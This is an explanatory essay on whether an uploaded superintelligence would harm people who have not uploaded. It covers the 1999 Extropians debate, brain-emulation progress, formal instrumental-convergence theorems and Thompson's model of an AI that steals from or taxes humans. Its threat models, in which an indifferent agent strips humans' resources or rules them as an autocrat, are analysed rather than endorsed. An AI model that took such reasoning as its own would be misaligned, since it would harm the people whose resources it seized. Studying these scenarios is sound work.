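# Whether a newly uploaded superintelligence would have reason to harm people who have not uploaded

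## Uploads, computronium and the debate of 1999

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think and remember as the original person did. The resulting mind is an upload, which researchers also call a whole brain emulation, or "em" for short. Nobody has made one, but people who expect the technology to arrive have argued since the 1990s about what the first uploads would do to everybody else. One question is whether an upload that made itself vastly more intelligent than any human would have reason to harm unuploaded people, the humans who still live in biological bodies.

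### From a brain to a superintelligence

The usual proposal starts with a dead brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron through the stack of images and record which neurons connect to which, producing a wiring diagram called the connectome. A program would then calculate how signals travel through the network. A real or virtual body would supply it with sights and sounds and carry out its movements.

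*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's behavior, while an emulation has to produce that behavior through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An upload has to be an emulation in this sense. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

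A superintelligence ("SI" in the posts of 1999) is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An upload would start out only as intelligent as the person it came from, but it could improve itself in ways a biological person can't. The simplest is to run faster. On hardware that runs the program a thousand times faster than biology, the upload would live through a year of thought in just under nine hours. An upload is also a file, so anyone with enough hardware could run a hundred copies of it at once.

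Uploads that run fast and in large numbers would still think like humans. To go further, an upload would have to alter its own mind. In *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, posted on 1 August, a participant in the debate who signed himself den Otter (1999) described how it might do this. The upload runs a copy of itself at very low speed, changes the copy's settings and watches what happens. It then deletes the copy or merges with it. If the change worked, the upload adopts it and starts the next round from its new state. He admitted that this would reduce the risks without removing them. Nobody knows whether a human mind could go through many such rounds and come out both sane and superintelligent, though participants in the debate mostly assumed that it could.

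All of this takes hardware, which needs matter and energy. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows, though people also use the word loosely for any matter turned into computer hardware. The largest computer usually discussed is the Matrioshka brain ("MB" in the 1999 posts), named after Russian nesting dolls. It is a set of nested shells around a star that uses the star's whole output. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off waste heat. Each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it and gives off cooler heat. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a Matrioshka brain around the Sun would have about two billion times the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

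### The threads on the Extropians list

The Extropians list was an e-mail forum where transhumanists, people who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits, discussed such things daily. In the summer of 1999, den Otter argued there with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who a year later co-founded the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their thread was about "IA vs. AI", or whether superintelligence should come from amplifying human intelligence, with uploading as the last step, or from a program that people write from scratch.

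Den Otter openly wanted to live and to become a superintelligence himself. He proposed a project, open to anyone, that would first enhance human intelligence by any reasonably safe means available. Later the members would upload together and upgrade themselves in step, with security good enough to stop anyone from "ascending on the sly", because he expected whoever got ahead to treat the rest as potential threats. Before that, they would test uploading on animals and then on human volunteers, preferably people who did not grasp what being uploaded could give them. He thought keen gamers would be eager to volunteer.

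Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI. His side of the exchange survives in passages that den Otter quoted. In them he gave a fifty per cent chance that superintelligences would be benevolent, but said he would still rather trust an AI than an upload, even himself. He also thought den Otter's plan was unworkable, because there was zero chance of keeping millions of uploads at the same level of intelligence while they upgraded. He wrote that anyone who uploaded before a superintelligence existed to help with the transfer was volunteering for suicide. Den Otter partly conceded the first point, saying that unconscious AI programs might hold the group together for a while, but that eventually each upload would look out only for himself.

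Charlie Stross, a British writer who later put Matrioshka brains into his novel *Accelerando*, joined the dispute in late November, when it was continuing under the subject line "Uploads and betrayal". He had no project to promote, but he found the whole framework of the debate disturbing and wanted to know what justified it. On 29 November, in *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, Stross (1999) asked why an uploaded superintelligence would do anything to harm people who had not yet uploaded, given that computing resources would at first be plentiful. He ended by asking, "Where's this paranoia coming from?"

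Two days later den Otter and Yudkowsky came close to a deal. Yudkowsky had offered to upload the whole group, start everyone up at the same moment and walk away. Alternatively, the group could upload him as a judge who would keep the others in step and receive no upgrade himself, or he could write an AI for the job. In *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, posted on 1 December, den Otter (1999) called the specialised AI an elegant compromise and asked for an "ascension initiative" to get it done. He now also allowed that there might never be a single uploading procedure, only a slow replacement of brain and body parts by hardware until the biological remainder had nothing left to do. That suited him, because he had said in August that a scan which merely produced a copy would be useless to the person scanned. A mind that arrives by gradual replacement is strictly not a copy, but the difference hardly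 matters to people who have not uploaded.

Nothing came of the initiative. By 24 March 2000, when den Otter posted *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (den Otter, 2000), the two were debating the odds of their rival plans. Yudkowsky's plan was now a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve humanity somewhat as an operating system serves its users and give everyone as much freedom as possible. He put its chance of success between 10 and 70 per cent, and the chance that any one member of an uploading group would prevail at 0.1 per cent or less. Den Otter thought 10 to 70 per cent was about right for the uploads too, because he expected them to prefer bargaining to fighting. No evidence supported any of these figures, and Yudkowsky said he had pulled an earlier estimate of 30 per cent out of the air.

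Yudkowsky measured the value of each outcome by the number of particles a person would have available for computing. He gave 10<sup>47</sup> for a person living under the Sysop and 10<sup>56</sup> for an upload that won everything. The second number is a billion times the first, apparently because the upload would have the solar system to itself instead of sharing it with several billion people.

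### How far brain emulation has come

Stross had opened his post with a different doubt, about whether uploading is possible at all. He wrote that if microtubules, the protein scaffolding inside each neuron, do a large part of the brain's computing, estimates of the brain's computing power based only on the signals between neurons would be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. A superintelligence on given hardware would then be that much less impressive compared with a human.

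Twenty-six years later, the general form of this doubt is still unresolved. Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's central unsolved problems, and some experts suspect that it needs detail down to individual molecules. Brain mapping, meanwhile, has advanced considerably. The table shows the state of the field as they found it in September 2025.

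| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals | 136 neurons in a virtual body, with zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
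| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale networks with statistically estimated wiring |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but there is still no model that reproduces its full behaviour. Randi and colleagues found one reason when they stimulated the worm's head neurons one at a time and measured the response in the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also influence each other chemically outside their synapses, and a connectome does not include that influence.

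The evidence from the fruit fly looks better. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of more than 127,000 fly neurons and adjusted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, until the feeding circuit behaved properly. The model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for a model so crude that its neurons are silent until stimulated, every synapse has the same basic strength, and nothing corresponds to the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits work. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report with four others, so its favourable account of his model is not independent.

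In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems went further and announced a complete fruit fly emulation in a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain was essentially Shiu's published model, and the new part, the link between brain and body, was still unreleased. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reports that a handful of neurons carried the commands from brain to body, with two types for turning, one for forward speed and one for extending the mouthparts. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human.

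Such demonstrations are weaker evidence than they look. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking showed nothing about either animal, and a lifelike gait is poor evidence that the brain behind it is a faithful copy. In September, the map of the male fly's nervous system set off a wave of videos in which fly brains appeared to play *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into how the demos worked and found that most of those whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) stated flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly.

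Raw computing power is no longer the main obstacle to uploading a human brain. Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they estimated its connections from brain scans that cannot resolve single cells, so the network does not reproduce a particular person's wiring, as an upload must. The largest human sample mapped in enough detail to show its wiring is the cubic millimetre in the table, and human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, while the whole world had perhaps 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025.

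Even a perfect map of the brain's connections would not be enough, because one also has to know how each connection behaves. Researchers can learn this in small animals by recording the living brain. In humans, a single probe records about a hundred neurons at a time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the whole brain cell by cell will never be feasible. Researchers will therefore have to learn to infer function from structure, probably in flies and fish first, which nobody can do yet. An upload could also hardly do without learning and long-term memory, which are a further problem because they keep changing the wiring itself.

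The report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), estimates that brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade if someone pays a few hundred million dollars. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, another of the report's authors, expects human brain emulations in "the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same estimate, but the institute employs one of the report's authors, so the two estimates are closer to one opinion than to two. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulations would make advanced AI safer, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure. Yudkowsky's 1999 bet looks better than den Otter's, at least on the order of arrival, and most later writing about hostile superintelligence concerns AI that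 was never a person.

### Motive and timing

There is no upload to observe, so the dispute has to rely on argument. Stross's post contains two questions, one about motive and one about timing. He asked why a superintelligent upload would harm anyone, then supported his doubts with an estimate of how long computing resources would last.

Whether an upload has a motive to harm other people depends on what it wants and what it loses because they exist. If the conflict is over resources, when the motive would take effect depends on how much matter and energy are within reach and how fast demand for them grows. An upload that always wants more computing could have the motive on its first day but no occasion to act on it for many years. One with modest wants might never develop the motive, however scarce computing became. A motive unrelated to scarcity, such as fear of the next person to upload,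 could take effect while almost all of the solar system was still unused.

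## The argument from competition for resources

Den Otter made his fullest case for conflict on 1 August 1999, in a post that also described how an upload might upgrade itself. He was answering Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, who had asked four days earlier why a superintelligence should regard newly uploaded people as harmful competition. Den Otter's answer can be summarized in six steps.

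1. A superintelligence can expand and alter its mind and body at will, and it has billions of years to do so. If it meets an obstacle, it builds more computing modules or tries new ways of thinking. If it feels lonely, it creates another mind or deletes the feeling.
2. It therefore has no need of peers, and their value to it is zero.
3. Other superintelligences may have goals that include harming or destroying it. (This step is about danger.)
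4. Unless resources are unlimited, the others leave less for it, and this could at some point seriously limit its development. (This step is about scarcity.)
5. The value of peers is therefore below zero. Den Otter suggests −1.
6. A rational mind always seeks a positive value, so it will try to limit the number of its competitors, including potential ones.

Either danger or scarcity would be enough to push the value of peers below zero, so an upload with unlimited matter could still have a reason to attack pre-emptively. Den Otter wrote only that the shortage could become serious "at some point", which is compatible with Stross's view that it would take years. Another writer on the list that year agreed that the atoms and energy within reach are finite but vast, but still expected early outbreaks of violence over the more convenient ones.

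The argument is also about peers, and people who have not uploaded are not peers of a superintelligence. The argument applies to them only as potential competitors, because some of them might upload later. Den Otter had made this point in July, when he called humans "annoying microbes which can spawn competition". But an upload that wants fewer competitors could refuse to upload anyone else, or guard the equipment, and leave the biological population alive. The −1 also shows only that the value is negative, not how large it is. If getting rid of a person would harm the upload more than the person's existence does, a rational upload would tolerate the person.

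### Resource acquisition as a subgoal

Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, gave the list an evolutionary version of the argument that August. *SI Comparative Advantage* (Bradbury 1999) quotes him as saying that superintelligences that want to control the material on which such minds run will proliferate "and others will become food". He thought it took religious faith to expect them to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms. This version holds even if most superintelligences aren't greedy, since the greedy ones would end up with the resources. But it requires a population of them and enough time for some to crowd out the rest, so it has little bearing on the first upload.

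Later writers, thinking of AI, replaced both versions with a more general claim. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces it to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any highly capable system would have reason to preserve itself, keep its goals and acquire resources, whatever its goals were. Nick Bostrom refined this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues an instrumental goal for the sake of something else, and such a goal is convergent if it helps with a very wide range of final goals. Acquiring matter and energy is the obvious example. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the job.

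Minsky's machine is indifferent to people rather than hostile. A hostile mind wants somebody to be worse off and will give up resources to bring that about. An indifferent mind won't give up resources either to hurt people or to spare them. It harms them when they are in the way of something useful, and it stops when harming them would take more resources than it gains. Making Earth harder to exploit would therefore protect people much better against an indifferent mind than against a hostile one.

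This argument does not depend on how the mind came to exist. A mathematician who uploads and cares about nothing except the Riemann hypothesis would have the same use for a planet-sized computer as Minsky's machine would. Whether anyone copied from a human brain would care about only one thing is a separate question.

### When an indifferent mind strips the region where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the general claim into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and some actions require particular resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the strategy with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every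 state the region could be in.

They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it takes some resources to start but returns more than it took, as building a solar panel does. They then prove three theorems about an agent that can get a cheap lunch from a region.

If the agent is indifferent to the region and has the starting resources to spare, at least one of its best strategies takes something from there, because it loses nothing by doing so. If the proceeds would also let it achieve more elsewhere, all of its best strategies take something. The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region up to some limit. This agent still takes from the region if it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

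The paper illustrates its theorems with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

Consider an example with three regions of four bits each. Two are empty space, with all eight bits set to 0. People live in the third, which reads 0101, and they want it to stay that way. The agent starts with no energy and scores one point for every 1 in space at the end. It is indifferent to the people's region.

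If the superintelligence leaves the people alone, it can burn four bits in space and use the energy to turn the other four into 1s, which scores 4. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can turn four bits in space into 1s without burning any there. It then burns two of the four remaining zeros and turns the other two into 1s, which brings its score to 6. No strategy scores higher, and the people's region ends as XXXX.

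With a thousand regions of empty space instead of two, the agent scores 2,000 if it spares the people and 2,002 if it doesn't. The people's bits now make up a tenth of a per cent of its final score rather than a third, but they are still worth two points, and an agent that only compares totals will take them however much it has elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this argument in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

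An agent could have reason to leave people alone if taking their resources used too much energy. The bit universe has no travel or resistance, but suppose that reaching the people's bits did use energy. The agent would gain one point by taking them if this used two units, but would leave them alone if it used more than four. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that taking people's resources would use enough energy in reality to deter an agent. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds on average 10<sup>8</sup> joules in living matter, roughly ten days' worth of sunlight.

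Concern for the people can also save them, if it is strong enough and aimed at the right thing. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus for leaving 0101 unchanged. With a bonus of one point it still strips the region, since 6 is more than 4 + 1, but with three points it spares it. Now suppose the agent instead values 1s in the people's region as much as 1s in space. It then sets to 1 or burns almost everything there, and 0101 disappears just as it would if the agent were indifferent. An upload that cared a great deal about people's welfare but had its own idea of what their welfare was could be as dangerous as one that didn't care.

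The model leaves out time. The agent values only the final state, so in the larger universe it scores 2,002 whether it burns the people's bits first or last. The theorems support den Otter on motive but don't contradict Stross on timing.

The theorems also describe an ideal agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real mind can find the best strategy in a complicated world, so the theorems only indicate what a very capable mind would do if it could work out how. Their agent also has the universe more or less to itself, and they say the model handles rivals only crudely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the related claim about power and concluded that it has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

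### Goals that a limited amount of resources can fulfil

The agent in the example always wants another 1. If it instead wanted only four 1s in space, it could get them from the two empty regions alone, and the people's bits would add nothing to its score. Such a goal is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fulfil it almost completely.

The indifferent agent would then have no reason either to strip the people's region or to leave it alone. The theorem that *every* best strategy takes something no longer applies, but the weaker one still does, so some of the agent's best strategies strip the region and others don't. If taking the bits has any downside for the agent, or if it cares about the people even slightly, an agent with satiable goals leaves them alone, whereas the agent that always wants more needed a bonus larger than two points to do so.

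But satiable goals are less safe than this suggests. A mind that has what it wants can still lose it, and more resources would help it guard against accidents and enemies. It may also use destructive means to get what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that an agent looking only for a good enough result could build a second, powerful agent to get it, and the second agent might not stop there.

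On the day of den Otter's post, Yudkowsky described a scenario at the other extreme. He had once imagined superintelligences that branch off 10<sup>60</sup> universes every second, so that a delay of one second would reduce the ultimate good by a factor of 10<sup>60</sup>. A mind with that goal would object to leaving people even a second or an atom. By August 1999 he had given up the scenario and said superintelligences were as likely as not to feel any urgency. But he later scored den Otter's plan and his own by particles per person, which again treated more as better without limit. An upload with satiable goals might gain little from having the whole solar system rather than a small share of it.

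### What other people are worth to a superintelligence

The fifth step of Den Otter's argument, that other minds are a net loss to a superintelligence, follows only because the second step assumes that they have no value. If their value to a superintelligence outweighs the danger they pose and the resources they use, it should want more of them.

In his July 1999 post, More argued that uploads would benefit from others uploading, because there would be "more persons with whom to have productive exchanges". He said that den Otter's reasoning would have us keep children ignorant, since educated children grow up to compete with us. He also looked forward to Africa becoming richer because it would add to the world's output of ideas, goods and services. He had made a similar case a year earlier, in *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?* (More, 1998), after den Otter claimed that a superintelligence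 needs no one. More doubted that any single mind would do everything for itself. He expected specialisation to continue and some superintelligences to help humans upgrade, because this would bring in minds with different points of view. He added that he expected to be among the first superintelligences and intended to uplift others, and he asked whether den Otter planned to stop him.

Phil Osborn, who joined the thread on 31 July, thought that a mind on its own would have trouble staying sane. He argued that a conscious intelligence needs constant feedback from the world, and that a relationship with another consciousness provides the best kind. He also believed that the universe limits how large a single mind can usefully be. The speed of light may explain this limit. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as Earth's orbit, which would feel like nearly twelve days to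 a mind running a thousand times faster than a biological one. Parts with such long delays between them will tend to act as separate minds.

Den Otter answered that cooperation is for the weak and limited. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted company could create another mind, and that past a certain level of power, competition does more harm than good. Yudkowsky agreed with him that a superintelligence would not need peers. But a mind created for company would also be a potential competitor, unless its maker could guarantee its loyalty forever. And other people could still be valuable to a superintelligence that didn't need them, just as someone who can cook may be better off if somebody else does it.

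Economists make this point precise with the principle of comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's example, using the figures DeLong quotes in *Comparative Advantage*, Portugal could produce its wine with 80 workers and its cloth with 90. England needed more workers to make the cloth, but Portugal still did better to concentrate on wine and buy English cloth. In August 1999 Anders Sandberg cited the principle against Assange, and a poster named Hibbert explained that it mattered for superintelligence because even a party that is better at everything gains if the others produce whatever they are least bad at.

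Suppose that in one hour an upload can produce 1,000 designs or repair 10 machines, while a human can produce one design or repair one machine. In the time a repair takes, the upload could produce 100 designs and the human could produce one. The upload has ten hours and needs ten repairs. If it does the repairs itself, it spends one hour on them and nine on design, and ends up with 9,000 designs. If the human does the repairs in exchange for 50 designs each, the upload produces 10,000 designs, gives the human 500 and keeps 9,500. The human spends ten hours on the repairs and could have produced only ten designs in that time.

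So people do have positive value to the upload, at least in this example. But the principle guarantees only that both sides do better than they would without trade, and that may not be enough for people to live on. The upload can be copied. If the hardware and electricity for another copy cost ten cents an hour, and the copy does ten repairs in that hour, nobody will pay a human more than a cent for a repair. A human who manages only one repair an hour then earns at most a cent an hour and starves, even though both sides still gain from trade.

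Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* gives a reason to expect that sort of competition. Uploads with only crude artificial fingers, eyes and ears could write novels or do mathematics, and with better bodies they might do most jobs. In the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise at first, while computers do only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more productive. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall. The machines in the model need not be uploads, but uploads fit it well because they could do the work that humans do now. People who own land or shares could live comfortably even if wages were very low, provided that the uploads respect their property.

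Yudkowsky pointed out this weakness in August 1999, objecting that comparative advantage fails if the worst producers are inefficiently using resources that the best producers could use instead. In the example, an hour of trade with the human is worth 50 designs to the upload. If the land and energy that keep the human alive could run even a tenth of another upload, taking them would be worth 100 designs an hour. Ricardo considered only whether to trade, but an upload strong enough to take what it wants would also consider seizing the resources.

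The LessWrong post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who are already protected but won't protect those who aren't. In its example, a person can make a hundred cat videos a day, and an AI could do so much more with that person's resources that it would try to take them even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. The same arithmetic applies to an upload, and the longer an AI or upload expects to last, the worse the odds it will accept.

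The participants in 1999 found two circumstances in which trade might still be the better option. Bradbury thought that a superintelligence would leave hopelessly inefficient producers alone if fetching their raw materials would take a century of a star's output. But he expected the same distances and delays to prevent most trade too, and they would hardly protect people on Earth from an upload that is also on Earth. Sandberg (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, disputed the idea that the first upload would become nearly omnipotent at once. If it improved gradually, it would do better to outsource much of the work, perhaps trading an old part of its own mind for a new user interface. It would have partners and competitors almost as powerful as itself, and economic ties even with the "ants". This seems to me the best case for trade with a newly uploaded mind, which would still depend on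 other people for electricity and replacement parts. The case weakens as the upload learns to supply itself.

### Thompson's model of a superintelligence that could steal

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models an AI's choice between trading with humans and stealing from them. The AI gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

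In the opening case, a government can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's computing power. The AI prefers stealing to trading, and trading to being punished. It therefore trades if the threat of punishment is credible, which requires that humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it.

Next Thompson makes the AI too strong for any government but gives it equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. It can now take everything (steal) or take less (skim). If it steals, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back. Call its income *S* in the period when it steals, *s* in every later period, and *T* in every period if it only skims. Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T* and *T* is larger than *s*. The AI also multiplies income by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait,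 so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. It skims if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, it skims as long as δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever is worth 60 to it and stealing only 28. The argument assumes that people can move, that the rivals don't collude and that the rival takes less than the thief they left. Thompson gives possible reasons for the rival's restraint, such as a lower demand for zinc, but he assumes it rather than deriving it.

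Thompson then removes the rivals from the model, so people can no longer leave and have no choices at all. The AI can still do better by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an "encompassing interest" in the output of his subjects. Taxing is better for the AI under the same inequality as before, with tax in place of skimming. An AI too impatient to meet this condition steals everything in every period, while a patient one rules as what Thompson calls a rational autocrat. He admits that the same logic would let it be a rational slave-owner who feeds and educates people because they are productive.

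In the last case, the AI encounters people only once, so it has no future income to protect. It would steal any surplus they produced, so they produce only what they need to survive, which leaves next to nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Thompson based this case on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the AI earns 3 by ignoring people and 5 by trading with them, it pays in advance as long as it values income after the wait at least three fifths as much as income now. The case depends on the AI having better things to do than take the little that people have.

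| Case | What people can do | Better result for them | Worse result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Punish theft | The AI trades | It steals without punishment |
| Rivals | Move away | It skims | It steals once, and the rival then takes less |
| Monopolist | Nothing | It taxes | It steals in every period |
| Single encounter | Produce no surplus | It pays in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

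Thompson's own payoffs don't support his claim that human welfare worsens from each case to the next. People who face a patient AI in a single encounter get the highest payoff available to them, the same as under a government that can punish theft. An impatient AI leaves them poor but doesn't rob them, which is still better than what the monopolist does. The monopolist's subjects could presumably also refuse to produce a surplus, but Thompson gives them no moves in that case.

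He concludes that the worst outcome requires the AI to be short-sighted and humans to have no credible sanctions and no way out. He thinks the AI would probably be patient, since a program with backups has no natural lifespan. Den Otter had also assumed that a superintelligence would be practically immortal and need not hurry, but still expected it to eliminate its competitors. One argument on LessWrong was that a longer future makes theft more attractive.

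They disagree because they assume different things about what happens after the theft. In Thompson's model the zinc comes from human work, so a thief's income drops to 2 and stays there. If the upload can instead run the mines with robots and get 8 in every later period, stealing earns it 10 once and then 8 forever, while taxing earns it 6 forever, so it prefers stealing however patient it is. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence better than humans at everything might leave the zinc to them and spend its own time on something like interstellar engineering. This argument also relies on comparative advantage, and it fails if the upload needs few resources to make copies of itself or machines that can do the mining.

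Paying in advance has a similar limit. A thief can't take zinc that nobody has mined yet, but could take the land that contains it and the sunlight that falls on that land, because both already exist. Thompson's model applies fairly easily to uploads because it doesn't depend on how the AI originated. Under the model, people are safe as long as their work is worth more to the upload than the matter and energy they take up. A new upload with no robots of its own would need that work more than an older one would.

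## The argument that early abundance postpones conflict

An upload that depends on human workers has a reason to leave people alone. In November 1999, Stross suggested a simpler reason, that a new upload would not be short of anything. His one-paragraph argument has four premises.

1. A human mind needs little computing, if Hans Moravec's estimate in his book *Robot* is right.
2. When the first people upload, there will be far more computing to go round than they need.
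3. A superintelligence has to enlarge itself before it can use so much, and this takes time.
4. A superintelligence has no reason to harm anyone without resource contention, which arises when one party's use of matter, energy or computing leaves less than another wants.

He concluded that there would be a "window of opportunity" between the first upload and the time when superintelligences compete so hard for computing that people who have not uploaded begin to suffer. He thought the window might last many years, and suggested considering how long it would take to turn the whole solar system into a Matrioshka brain.

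The fourth premise leaves out motives such as fear, which do not depend on scarcity, and measurement can't settle it. The other three are about quantities. Stross did not say whether he meant existing computers or raw matter that someone could turn into computers. Raw matter is by far the larger supply, but an upload can't think with it until someone has built the hardware, so it makes sense to consider existing computers first.

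### How much computing a mind needs

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers already knew roughly how much computing it takes to detect edges and movement. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina.

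Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He estimated that signalling between neurons and learning together take 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and argued that the brain's other signals would add little. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Hanson had assumed the same figure in 1994.

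But Moravec and Carlsmith were asking how much computation it takes to do the brain's work with any program. An upload has to reproduce the internal workings of a particular brain, which is likely to take much more. In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that an upload running in real time would most likely need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, according to Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). The low end covers the electrical spikes that neurons send each other, while the high end includes chemistry inside the cells.

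Stross therefore took his first premise from an estimate for a different kind of mind. For an upload, even the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range is ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Converting between units adds more uncertainty. Sotala warns that there is no reliable way to convert instructions into floating-point operations, so he uses a rule of thumb, which gives 10<sup>11</sup> for Moravec's estimate, a thousandth of Moravec's own number.

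### How many minds today's computers could run

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. The H100 is the Nvidia processor that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a chip as two H100s if its peak rate of eight-bit operations is twice an H100's. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations a second, so 20 million can perform about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Dividing this by the number of operations a second that one mind needs gives the number of minds the chips could run in real time.

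| Estimate | Operations per second for one mind | Minds the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10<sup>13</sup> | 4 billion |
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | 400 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 40 million |
| Carlsmith, high | 10<sup>17</sup> | 400,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, low | 10<sup>18</sup> | 40,000 |
| Moravec, if the brain is 10<sup>10</sup> times more complex | 10<sup>24</sup> | One, at 1/25 of normal speed |
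| Sandberg and Bostrom, high | 10<sup>25</sup> | One, at 1/250 of normal speed |
| Moravec, if the brain is 10<sup>12</sup> times more complex | 10<sup>26</sup> | One, at 1/2,500 of normal speed |

Stross's second premise holds comfortably on Moravec's estimate, at least for the first uploads. It would not hold for long if uploading became popular, because 400 million people is only about a twentieth of the world's population. On Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate, all the AI chips on Earth could run the population of a small town, and on their high estimate the chips could not run one person at normal speed.

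Most of Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which hardly matters next to a range this wide. A more serious problem is that the table uses theoretical peak performance, while real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) mentions a test with one large language model in which Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated for it.

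Brain simulations may need far more hardware. Lu and colleagues' human-scale network would need between 0.9 and 1.7 million graphics processors to run in real time, even if speed rose in proportion to their number. If each of those processors was as powerful as an H100, the 20 million in the table could run between 12 and 22 such networks. Those processors may well have been weaker, in which case the 20 million could run more networks, but still far fewer than 400 million.

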